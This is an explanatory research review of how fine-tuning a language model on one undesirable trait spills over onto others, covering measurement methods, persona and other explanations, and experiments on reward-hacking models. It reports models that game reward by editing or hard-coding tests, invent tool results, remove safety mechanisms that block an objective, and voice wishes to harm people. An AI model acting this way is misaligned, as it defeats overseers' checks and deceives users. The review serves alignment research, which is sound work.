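# Spillover between undesirable traits when a language model is fine-tuned on only one

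## What spillover is and how it is measured

After a large language model's general training, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further, for a shorter time, to change a particular behaviour. Other behaviours often change too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheat on automated tests by editing the tests, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. When they then asked the model questions that called for a tool it did not have, it claimed to have results from it more often than a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on coding answers that left the tests alone.

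Spillover is a change in one trait that comes from training a different one. The target trait is the one the training aims to raise, for example cheating on tests. Every other trait that researchers measure is an off-target trait, for example claiming results from unavailable tools. Spillover can raise or lower a trait, and it can involve harmless traits. Undesirable traits get most of the attention because a developer who tolerates a small fault may also be getting a larger one.

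### Traits and training methods

Sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them in ways that sacrifice accuracy. Hallucination means confidently stating invented facts. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, as the test-cheating model did. Reward tampering goes further, with the model altering the mechanism that computes the reward.

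Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful or hostile behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad data. Betley and colleagues named it in 2025 after finding that GPT-4o, fine-tuned only on insecure code, sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money. It is the most dramatic form of spillover. Most spillover is milder, and a model can become somewhat more sycophantic without becoming hostile. Some explanations of emergent misalignment rely on the idea of a persona, a consistent character with a set of traits that a model can take on.

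Researchers raise a target trait in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they give the model example answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO, an RL algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Wang and colleagues point out that RL supplies much less information than SFT, because a reward is a single number while an example answer carries tone, vocabulary and a way of reasoning. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on generated articles and posts to implant a belief or knowledge. Researchers can add inoculation prompting to these methods, telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is requested or acceptable so that the behaviour generalizes less.

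*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how off-target traits can rise during RL even when the reward measures exactly what it should. It compares this spillover to what happened in the silver foxes that Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. He selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails.

### Changes that can pass for spillover

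If a model that learns to flatter people about their poems also flatters them about their business plans, that is wider use of the target trait rather than spillover. If it counted as spillover, almost all training would produce it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, distinguish the two in EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. When a training set directly targets one of the eight, they report the rise in that behaviour separately, as a check that the training worked.

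What counts as spillover is less clear when the traits are closely related. Power-seeking and self-preservation, for example, overlap in meaning, so a rise in one almost implies a rise in the other. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* that their measure of spillover treats such pairs the same as pairs with no obvious connection.

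A fine-tuned model may also have become less capable. If it confidently gives a wrong date, the answer looks like a hallucination whether the model has learned to invent things or has lost the fact. Domingues and colleagues therefore run three tests that need no judgement calls (science questions, arithmetic problems and instruction following) and flag any case where capability drops by more than five percentage points while misbehaviour rises. Of their eight models, Ministral-3-14B showed the largest average rise in misbehaviour, 0.565 on a scale where 1 is the worst attainable. It also lost 6.67 points of capability, which may account for part of that rise. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.85 points, but its average rise in misbehaviour was only 0.217, which suggests that lost capability isn't the only cause.

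Some output barely counts as an answer. When asked for help with a hangover, one of the coding models in Wang and colleagues' experiments returned a Python function. They sort such output into four categories (off-topic, garbled, refusal, and satirical or absurd) and sample a new answer whenever one appears, because many responses flagged as misaligned in their early experiments belonged in these categories. This screening can change a conclusion. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers, misalignment scores rose within five to ten training steps, but so did incoherence. Once they set a limit on incoherence, less than 1% misalignment remained.

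However, screening out incoherent answers shrinks the sample and may skew it. In the EMERGE experiments, the share of coherent answers fell in all eight models, by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. Researchers also need a separate rule for scoring refusals. Domingues and colleagues count a refusal as the good outcome when the request is dangerous, but exclude it when the question has a factual answer, because a refusal gives them no answer to check.

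### The basic experiment and its control

To test whether trait A spills over onto trait B, researchers first score the original model on B. They then train a copy of it on A, check that A rose, and score B again on the same questions. If A didn't rise, the test can't show whether raising A affects B. As a control, they train another copy with the same amount and kind of training but without A, and score it on B in the same way. Because both copies start from the same model, the difference between their final B scores measures the effect of A on B.

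The control, "the same training without A", depends on the method. In SFT, researchers can keep the prompts and replace the bad answers with good ones, as Domingues and colleagues did for twelve of their thirteen training sets. In RL on coding tasks, they can close the loopholes to get a no-hack baseline. Wang and colleagues' baseline was a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family, trained on the same kind of programming tasks with a stricter grader. It attempted to cheat close to 0% of the time. Hunter and colleagues raised 24 traits one at a time, and their controls were training sets designed to bring out no trait in particular.

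*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how a missing control can affect results. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice and counted how often it refused clearly harmful requests.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.1% |
| Fine-tuned on correct medical advice | 78.6% |
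| Fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical advice | 62.3% |

The harmful content in the bad medical advice accounts for a drop of about 16 points in the refusal rate, measured from the middle row to the last. The drop from the first row to the last is almost 25 points, but the rest of it came from fine-tuning itself or from chance. The test had only 35 requests, and Kaplan treats the gap between the first two rows as within the noise.

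Drift is change that follows fine-tuning regardless of the target. Wang and colleagues found that hallucination increased with any fine-tuning, benign or malicious, so in one comparison they subtract the score of a model fine-tuned on secure code. In Qwen3.5-9B, Hunter and colleagues found that training that targeted no particular trait shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. Drift can also fluctuate during training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks how likely models are to favour particular animals while they train on data with no intended preference. Some of these probabilities rose, some fell, and some spiked and then returned. The more likely a preference was at the start, the more it fluctuated (correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings). Measuring such a trait only once before training and once after could therefore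 capture a temporary fluctuation.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on harmless but odd data, then gave them the usual test for emergent misalignment. The test classed 5.88% of coherent answers as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological ones. They cite another group's rate of 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. Gupta and colleagues conclude that benign data can produce emergent misalignment, but the test may instead be picking up something other than misalignment. Either way, a rate of 4 or 5% after training on bad data means little without the rate for harmless data under the same procedure.

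Control data can also distort the measurement. If its answers are conspicuously careful, they might make a model more cautious, and the gap between the two fine-tuned copies would then exaggerate the effect of the bad data. This is one reason to report the original model's score alongside both.

### From judge scores to a spillover value

Most of these traits show up in free text, which no simple program can score. Researchers therefore use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers against a written rubric. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduces a common pair of instructions that tell the judge to rate each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. These cut-offs give simple percentages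 but lose information, because a coherent answer whose alignment score drops from 31 to 29 becomes misaligned, while one that drops from 90 to 35 does not.

Hunter and colleagues use the full range of scores. Their judge first checks whether an answer contains any evidence about the trait, and they discard answers that don't. The judge then gives each remaining answer a score s between 0 and 100, and the calculation is as follows.

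1. Turn the score into a fraction q = (s + 0.5) / 101. The added half and the 101 keep q strictly between 0 and 1, so that the next step works even for scores of 0 and 100.
2. Take the logit of the fraction, logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q)). This is 0 when q is one half, negative below that and positive above it, and it stretches the two ends of the scale.
3. Average the logits over all the test prompts for trait B.
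4. Divide by σ, the standard deviation of the per-prompt logits for B across the original model and all the versions of it that the same training method produced. This puts traits with very different spreads on a common footing.

If z(B) stands for the result, then

spillover from A to B = z(B) after training on A − z(B) before training.

In an invented example, a model's answers score 10 for sycophancy on every prompt before training and 30 on every prompt after learning to cheat on coding tests. The first score gives q = 10.5/101, or about 0.104, with a logit of about −2.15. The second gives q = 30.5/101, or about 0.302, with a logit of about −0.84. The logit rises by about 1.32. If σ is 2, the spillover is 0.66, so sycophancy rises by about two thirds of a standard deviation.

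The same 20-point change would give a smaller spillover in the middle of the scale. A rise from 50 to 70 moves the logit from 0 to 0.84 and gives a spillover of 0.42. The formula compares the trained model with the untrained one and has no control, so its result includes drift. Hunter and colleagues estimate drift separately, from the neutral training runs and the average effect of training on all the other traits.

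### Floors, ceilings and other sources of error

A trait that scores near the bottom or top of the scale before fine-tuning has little room to move further in that direction, so an apparent absence of spillover may only reflect that limit. Hunter and colleagues treat a trait as being at a floor or ceiling if more than half of its baseline scores are at most 5 or at least 95. When they test whether spillover runs equally in both directions, they exclude cases where such a trait barely moved.

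Stretching the ends of the scale helps reveal small changes there, but it also magnifies noise. In the invented example, if the judge gives an answer 2 points instead of 0, the logit rises by 1.63, more than it does when the score goes from 10 to 30.

Domingues and colleagues instead divide the rise in a behaviour by the room it had left to rise. If the rate is r before training and r′ after, the shift is (r′ − r) / (1 − r). A behaviour that goes from 60% to 80% of answers gets a shift of 0.5, and one that goes from 0% to 20% gets 0.2. This is fair to traits that start high, but it can make small rises in them look large. In EMERGE, the models already behaved deceptively in 46 to 70% of answers before fine-tuning, so the large shifts in deception are shares of the remaining 30 to 54%.

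Of the two kinds of judge error, random error seems to be the smaller concern. When Kaplan had 600 replies scored twice, 98.5% got the same label both times. Hunter and colleagues had a second judge model re-score 1,200 answers. Its scores had an overall rank correlation of 0.92 with the first judge's, though the correlation for individual traits ranged from 0.69 to 0.95.

Two judges that agree may still share a bias. Kaplan argues that a constant bias cancels out because it affects the scores before and after training equally. That holds only if training doesn't change whatever the judge is biased about. If a judge mistakes a blunt tone for hostility, and training on A makes the model blunt, the result will look like spillover onto hostility. The obvious safeguard is to compare the judge with human raters, but such comparisons have been limited so far. Hunter and colleagues did spot checks,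 EMERGE used a single annotator, and Kaplan had an AI assistant label 60 replies and labelled 20 of those himself.

Test questions for B can also overlap with the training on A. A request for malware is a reasonable test of willingness to help with dangerous projects, but it is close to the training task for a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Domingues and colleagues sort their test items into 15 subject areas, remove those that match the training data, and drop any behaviour with fewer than 100 items left. Hunter and colleagues check for overlap between traits by scoring every reference answer for one trait on the rubrics of all the others. They rewrite or replace questions that elicit more than one unintended trait.

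None of this removes other traits from the training data. As Hunter and colleagues admit, example answers written to show one trait usually carry hints of others, and if the examples of narcissism are also rude, a rise in rudeness is partly imitation of those examples.

Models answer differently each time they are asked, and two training runs on the same data can produce different models. Kaplan measures the first kind of variation by having every model answer every question twice. Any difference between the two sets of answers is noise, and on questions about self-interest it was typically around 3 percentage points. He uses this to calculate the smallest change that his test would detect 80% of the time. For refusals of harmful requests, that was between 11 and 23 points, so the test could miss a substantial change. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

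Variation between training runs takes more computation to measure because the model has to be trained again. Kaplan repeated three fine-tunes from different random starting points, and the results agreed within their margins of error. Hunter and colleagues trained once for each combination of trait, method and model, and Domingues and colleagues trained once for each combination of model and training set. Their error bars therefore don't include variation between runs, so a surprising result for a single pair of traits in either study is less reliable than a pattern that recurs across models.

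Test settings can affect measured spillover more than any of the factors above. For example, some models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can switch this off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, then tested whether it would take more resources or power than a task needed. With reasoning on, it gave the acceptable answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained on correct advice, a difference he could not distinguish from zero. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points.

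## Four explanations of spillover and what each predicts

If a model fine-tuned to cheat on coding tests also starts inventing tool results, at least four explanations are possible. The model may have taken on a bad character who does both. Cheating and inventing results may belong to a cluster of traits that change together while other traits stay the same. The model may have learned from its training text that an assistant who cheats unprompted probably lies as well. Or fine-tuning may have weakened the earlier training that kept the model honest, in which case almost any data might have had the same effect.

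Researchers developed most of these explanations to account for emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues note that the explanations make competing predictions. But the evidence for each comes from different data, models and training set-ups, so nobody has been able to test them against each other.

### A shared persona

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict how documents continue. Predicting what someone in a story will do next requires some model of that person. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story completed by a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been pretrained. In the story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't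 know. Later training teaches the model to answer users, and on this account it does so by refining one character, the Assistant.

Under the persona selection model, pretraining leaves a language model with a probability distribution over the characters that the Assistant might be. Each later training example, a prompt x with an answer y, then serves as evidence about which character it is. Characters who would probably give that answer become more likely and the others become less likely, as in Bayes' rule:

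P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character).

In a hypothetical example, a model starts out treating the Assistant as almost certainly helpful and is then fine-tuned on code with security holes that the user didn't ask for.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of writing such code | Probability after 1 example | Probability after 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 98% | 1% | 58% | 0.1% |
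| Sarcastic | 1.5% | 30% | 27% | 39% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 50% | 15% | 61% |

The malicious character starts as the least likely and becomes the most likely because it predicts the data best. The model then also becomes more likely to do other things malicious characters do, such as threatening people, even though the training data contained only code. Real training makes small adjustments to a model's parameters, so three examples would have far less effect. Marks and colleagues offer the Bayesian picture as a way to think about the outcome.

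The same reasoning applies to cases that don't involve malice. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38. Someone who uses those names probably lives in the 19th century, when the country had 38 states.

Wang and colleagues similarly argue that fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies bad characters the model learned in pretraining, because those characters make the bad answers more probable and so reduce the training error. They found features inside GPT-4o that correspond to such characters, and they also have behavioural evidence. RL that rewarded wrong advice also produced broad misalignment. Since a reward gives a model very little information about what a bad character is like, they suspect that the model already had a representation of one. Some of the reasoning models they trained this way mentioned another identity,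 such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona", while working out an answer.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open models. It searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text linked to the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This is consistent with the features originating in pretraining but doesn't prove it, because a feature that represents malice would respond to villain stories wherever it came from.

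Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, use "character" for the lasting disposition a model learns and "persona" for how it shows in a given conversation. A model can therefore have a bad character that stays hidden until a prompt brings it out. They fine-tuned two open models on questions about health, careers and car maintenance, with answers written in an evil character. For comparison, they trained other copies on wrong answers with no particular character. The models trained on evil answers became much more malicious, while those trained on wrong answers scored near zero for misalignment. The wrong answers also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the evil ones barely changed them, so lost ability doesn't explain the malice.

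However, the evil answers already displayed malice, so malice on other topics is a wider use of the target trait rather than spillover. The experiment shows that a character carries over from one subject to another, but it doesn't show that training on a lesser fault can bring out such a character. Su and colleagues don't claim that character is the only hidden variable.

The persona explanation has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, a single dimension runs from good to bad, and any bad example pushes the model toward the bad end. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers some support. Four unrelated training domains shared a small set of directions in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and these directions existed before any fine-tuning on bad data. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers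 to zero, while removing a random set of the same size changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But removing them also stopped the model from picking up the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have prevented the model from learning that behaviour rather than stopped it from spreading.

In the weak form, there are many characters, each with its own mix of traits, and the training data determines which become more likely. Marks and colleagues hold this version, describing the trained Assistant as a range of possible characters rather than a single consistent one. The conversation can also change how likely each one is.

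Some results favour the weak form over the strong one. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of bad data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. A defender of the strong form could reply that villains often claim to be good, but a theory that fits either self-description predicts less. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that prompting a model to play an evil persona did not reproduce the pattern seen in emergent misalignment, which also counts against a general switch to an evil character.

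Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the characters explain. At one extreme, the underlying model has its own aims and the Assistant is a mask. At the other, the model is neutral and only simulates the character. They also discuss behaviour that no plausible character would show, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 answering that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a limited model performing the character badly. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because odd behaviour can count either as a trait of the character or as a poor performance of it.

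### Several partly separate dispositions

Psychologists group narcissism, manipulativeness, psychopathy and sadism as the "Dark Tetrad" because people who score high on one tend to score high on the others. Language models may have similar clusters of traits. If so, raising one trait would raise the others in its cluster and leave traits outside it mostly unchanged. Fewer researchers openly argue for this explanation than for the persona account, and it comes mainly from researchers who measure many traits at once. Hunter and colleagues come closest to proposing it. They found three clusters that account for about half of the variation among the traits they raised.

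Domingues and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is better understood as a pattern of changes in distinct behaviours than as a single rate. In the usual test, a model answers eight open-ended questions, and the rate is the percentage of its answers that are misaligned. They compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on this test. For each pair, they found the largest difference among the eight behaviours they measured. The median of these differences was 0.28, compared with about 0.07 expected from sampling noise alone. The single rate explained 79% of the variation in anti-human sentiment but only 28% of the variation in deception. A model that looks safe on the usual test may therefore have become much more deceptive.

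The content of the training data seems to matter too. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control or to violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Giving harmful advice is close to the training task, though, so that result is weak evidence for a separate disposition.

The dispositions can't be wholly separate. In the same data from Domingues and colleagues, the rate on the eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average shift across all eight behaviours. Models that got worse in one respect usually got worse in others, which suggests that the dispositions have a common component as well as separate ones.

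This explanation resembles the weak form of the persona account but differs in what links the traits. If characters link them, the combinations can change with the training data. One training set might suggest a con artist, who flatters and lies, and another a bully, who lies and insults. If the model has fixed clusters of traits, training that increases flattery should increase the same other traits whichever examples are used.

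### Learned associations

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on two datasets in which the assistant gives identical insecure code. In one, the user makes an ordinary request and receives code with a security hole. In the other, the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Only the first dataset produced broad misalignment, so training on insecure code was evidently not enough to cause it.

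On the associative view, which traits spread depends on what the trained behaviour implies about the assistant in that context. Unrequested security holes suggest malice, while requested ones suggest only that the assistant follows instructions. Domingues and colleagues attribute this account to Betley and colleagues and to Dubiński and colleagues. The account also explains why spillover can stay within one context. Hunter and colleagues recount the case of a model that was trained to write insecure code only after a trigger, and that became broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present.

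In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) examined how the two datasets act on a model during training. For each example he calculated the gradient, the direction in which that example would push the model's parameters. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often unrelated or opposed, even though the answers were the same. He concludes that the model learns from the intent implied by the prompt as well as from the code. The result is weakened by his subtracting the average gradient before making the comparison. If that average covered both datasets, the subtraction removed whatever their gradients had in common and made them look more opposed than they are.

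Changing the association itself would give more direct evidence. According to a second-hand description in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic eliminated the emergent misalignment in 2025 by using documents in the style of pretraining text to break the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behaviour.

Training with a harmless purpose could also spill over through associations. Marks and colleagues consider a developer who wants to keep a model's hidden instructions confidential and could train the model to say either that it doesn't know the instructions or that it can't reveal them. Both answers protect the instructions, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the model more willing to lie elsewhere.

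The weakness of this explanation is that researchers can find an association between almost any two behaviours after seeing the results. To test it, they need to state the association before training, or create one themselves and check that the spillover follows it.

### Non-specific change

Giordani's own explanation is that fine-tuning on insecure code weakens the model's earlier alignment training, so the model returns to the behaviour of the base model, the version that has only been through pretraining. On this view, emergent misalignment involves little that is new.

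He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions, and a copy of that version fine-tuned on insecure code. In one test, he measured the probability each model assigned to a particular answer to a question about the assistant's wishes. In that answer, the assistant says it wants to kill humans who are dangerous to it. The instruction-tuned model assigned this answer a low probability. The base model and the insecure-code model assigned it much higher, similar probabilities.

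He also looked at the models' internal activity while they processed insecure code. He subtracted the base model's average activity from that of the instruction-tuned model and treated the difference as the direction of alignment. On this measure, the insecure-code model stayed near the instruction-tuned model in the early layers but moved towards the base model in the deeper layers.

That direction captures everything that instruction training changed, including tone and formatting, so a model can move along it without losing alignment. The comparison also lacks a copy fine-tuned on secure code, so it can't show whether the bad content mattered. Hunter and colleagues provide independent support, since they found that Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards its base model whichever trait they targeted.

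Non-specific change does not easily explain the more hostile forms of spillover. If any fine-tuning were enough, fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts should also produce misalignment, but Domingues and colleagues found almost none in their matched controls. Misalignment also does not simply follow lost coherence, since Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence in their experiments but became only moderately misaligned.

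Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made this version about as misaligned as it did the ordinary GPT-4o. Losing refusal training can't explain that result, because this version had no such training. But it had learned to be helpful, and fine-tuning might have undone that instead.

Recovery is also fast. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and Wang and colleagues reduced its misalignment to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. That is hardly enough to rebuild training that had been destroyed, though it might restore training that had only been suppressed. Non-specific change explains mild shifts, such as a few more hallucinations or a few fewer refusals, more convincingly than it explains responses that express a desire to harm people.

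### Where the explanations overlap

The persona and associative explanations are the hardest to tell apart. If the user in the invented example had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have written it about equally often, and their probabilities would have stayed at 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%. Marks and colleagues make the same point with a child who plays a bully in a school play. Praising the performance teaches acting, without encouraging bullying the way praise for real bullying would. They also explain inoculation prompting this way, so its success doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

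Teaching a model new associations may not show which explanation is right either. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model used German when told to answer as Pangolin, even though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. An associative theorist would call this a learned link, while Marks and colleagues interpret it as information about a character.

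Erosion and personas can also work together. The base model contains all the characters from pretraining, so fine-tuning could weaken the Assistant and make other characters more likely to appear. The two accounts differ on how hostile the model should become. A model that is only reverting should end up about as hostile as its base model, whereas one trained on data that favours a villain can become more hostile than that. Giordani found that the fine-tuned and base models assigned similar probabilities to a murderous wish, which fits reversion, but he needs the same result across many kinds of harmful answer.

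His results also overlap with the strong persona account. He found that one of the main directions in which instruction training changes the model's response to insecure code closely matches the main direction for toxic chat. Weakening something the two share could therefore affect both. Domingues and colleagues list his paper among the persona explanations.

The strong persona account and the separate dispositions account conflict most clearly, because a single good-to-bad dimension can't produce independent clusters. Non-specific change can add to any of the other effects, and may have done so in Kaplan's test of refusals.

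Comparing spillover in both directions may help distinguish the explanations. If characters or associations drive spillover, training a model to con people should raise flattery more than training it to flatter raises conning, because most con artists flatter people but most flatterers aren't con artists. If fixed clusters drive it, spillover should be about equal in both directions. If the change is purely non-specific, flattery would shift by the same amount whichever trait was trained, so spillover in the two directions would match only by coincidence.

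Comparing training methods is another possible test. Hunter and colleagues found that SFT and RL produce different spillover even when they target the same trait, and they argue that the persona selection model doesn't explain this. A defender of the model could answer that the example answers used in SFT contain more clues about a character than the rewards used in RL, but would then have to predict which character each method makes more likely.

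The explanations' advocates made few of the predictions below. Most follow from each explanation's proposed mechanism, assuming that the traits can still increase or decrease.

| Question | Shared persona, strong form | Shared persona, weak form | Separate dispositions | Learned associations | Non-specific change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How broad is spillover? | All undesirable traits rise together | As broad as the character that the data suggests | Mostly limited to the target trait's cluster | Anything from none to very broad, depending on what the behaviour implies | Broad, affecting whatever earlier training had shaped |
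| Is it selective? | No | Yes, and the combination varies with the character | Yes, with the same clusters whatever the data | Yes, and it can vary with context | Some traits move more than others, but the target makes no difference |
| Does it run equally in both directions? | Roughly | Often not | Roughly, within a cluster | Often not | Only by coincidence |
| Does it depend on the training method? | Little, if the target trait rises equally | Somewhat, because example answers reveal more about a character than rewards do | Little | Yes, if the method changes what the behaviour implies | Yes, with more change from longer or more disruptive training |
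| Does reframing the behaviour stop it? | Yes, if the behaviour no longer counts as bad | Yes, if a helpful character would now do the same | Only partly, because the target trait still raises its cluster | Yes, if the new frame breaks the association | No |

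## Whether reward hacking spreads to deception, sabotage and hostility

A model that cheats on coding tests has learned to make failed work count as success. It might then start telling users that it has done things it hasn't, or weakening the checks people place on it. It might also become openly hostile, as GPT-4o did after training on insecure code. Several experiments have found more deception or sabotage in models that learned to cheat, but open hostility has been much rarer.

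Early reports suggested that reward hacking spreads widely to other undesirable traits. By second-hand accounts, Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that training on milder gaming, including sycophancy, led to some reward tampering. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, summarize two 2025 papers that found broader effects. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on toy conversations in which the assistant hacks its reward, and some but not all of the models became misaligned in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on Anthropic's own coding tasks and found strong misalignment on every test they used, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors.

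### OpenAI's two cheating models

Wang and colleagues studied two OpenAI models that had learned to cheat. GPT-4o learned by imitating the 6,000 cheating answers. A model from the o3-mini family learned through RL with a grader that didn't detect changes to the tests, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. They compared GPT-4o with the copy trained on answers that left the tests unchanged, and the o3-mini model with the baseline trained for the same number of steps with the stricter grader.

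All four models scored 0% on the main test for emergent misalignment, which has 44 questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world.

The same test readily picked up misalignment in copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice, so it can detect hostility in that model. But it counts an answer as misaligned only if the answer shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes something illegal or unethical, so a wish for more power doesn't count.

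Suspecting that cheating might have subtler effects, Wang and colleagues ran three more tests.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Cheating GPT-4o against its control | Cheating o3-mini against its control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool deception | Confidently answering a question that needs a tool the model doesn't have | Higher | Higher |
| Oversight sabotage | Removing a safety mechanism that gets in the way of an assigned objective | Higher | Higher |
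| Invented facts | Answering questions about events after the model's training data ends | Higher | No substantial increase |

Chowdhury and colleagues had earlier noticed tool deception in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and guessed that reward hacking was partly responsible. The first result makes that guess more credible, because the two o3-mini models trained on the same kinds of task but differed in how strict the grader was.

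Wang and colleagues also tracked tool deception and oversight sabotage in o3-mini during training. Both increased in the cheating model and decreased in the control, so the control's improvement accounts for only part of the final gap between the two models.

Neither of these behaviours requires ill will, and both may be close to reward hacking in a wider range of situations. A model that answers as if it had used a missing tool is presenting unfinished work as finished, much as it does when it hard-codes a test result. The sabotage scenarios give the model an objective that conflicts with a safety mechanism, such as making its own software more efficient when safety checks slow it down. A model that has learned to raise a score at the expense of anything the score doesn't measure could remove those checks without any hostility to the people who added them.

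Inventing facts is less closely related to cheating, since the questions offer no score to exploit. It is also the trait on which the two models differ. This may be because GPT-4o was trained on example answers that presented fake solutions confidently, and it could have learned that confidence along with the cheating. o3-mini was trained with RL, without such examples. However, the models also differ in other ways, so the training method may not be the cause.

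Wang and colleagues then searched GPT-4o's internal activity for features, which are directions that correspond to recognizable concepts. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, and strengthening it makes the original GPT-4o misaligned. It was more active in the cheating model than in the control, though less active than in models trained on bad advice or insecure code. Since the cheating model still scored 0% on the main test, Wang and colleagues suggest that the feature could be used as an early warning of unwanted generalization. The experiment doesn't test whether a rise in the feature's activity predicts hostility later in training.

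In a preliminary search for other features, the researchers picked those most active on all three narrower tests (tool deception, oversight sabotage and invented facts) after the cheating fine-tune, then strengthened them in the original GPT-4o. A feature for one character deceiving another was the second most effective at raising tool deception, and a feature for descriptions of crimes was the most effective at raising oversight sabotage. Strengthening either one raised scores on all three tests, while strengthening the toxic persona feature raised sabotage and invented facts but not tool deception.

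If a single evil character produced every undesirable trait, strengthening its feature should have raised all three. The exception fits the weak form of the persona account better, because a character can be dishonest without being cruel. It also fits the view that the traits are partly separate dispositions, in which case overlap between their features would explain why they tend to rise together. However, strengthening a feature by hand shows only that the feature can produce a behaviour, and something else may have produced it in the fine-tuned model.

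### A replication with open models

Outside researchers can't repeat MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment exactly, because they don't have Anthropic's training tasks or model weights. In the 2026 paper *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reproduced it as closely as they could with open tasks and models. They used the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, whose developers publish every stage of its training, and OpenAI's open reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

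Golechha and colleagues trained the models with a variant of the RL algorithm GRPO on competitive programming problems with three loopholes, each of which let failing code register as a pass. They kept only very hard problems, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 5%, so cheating was by far the easiest way to earn reward. Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as setting out the reasoning in the required format.

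In the prompted setting, the instructions described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them in most runs. In the document setting, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts that described the loopholes, then on 100,000 ordinary examples of following instructions. The task instructions in RL didn't mention the loopholes. When asked general questions about reward hacking, these models mentioned the specific loopholes 25 to 30% of the time, compared with 0 to 7% for models that hadn't trained on the documents. Knowing about the loopholes wasn't enough to make a model exploit them, since both Olmo models learned to cheat during RL but neither GPT-OSS model did.

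Golechha and colleagues also trained no-hack baselines on the same problems.

Golechha and colleagues started from the six misalignment tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, but found two of them unsuitable for open models. One asked the model about its goals, and its judge had marked evasive answers such as "I do not have goals" as misaligned. The other required the model to read a simple cipher, which most of the open models couldn't do. That left four tests:

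- the open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues;
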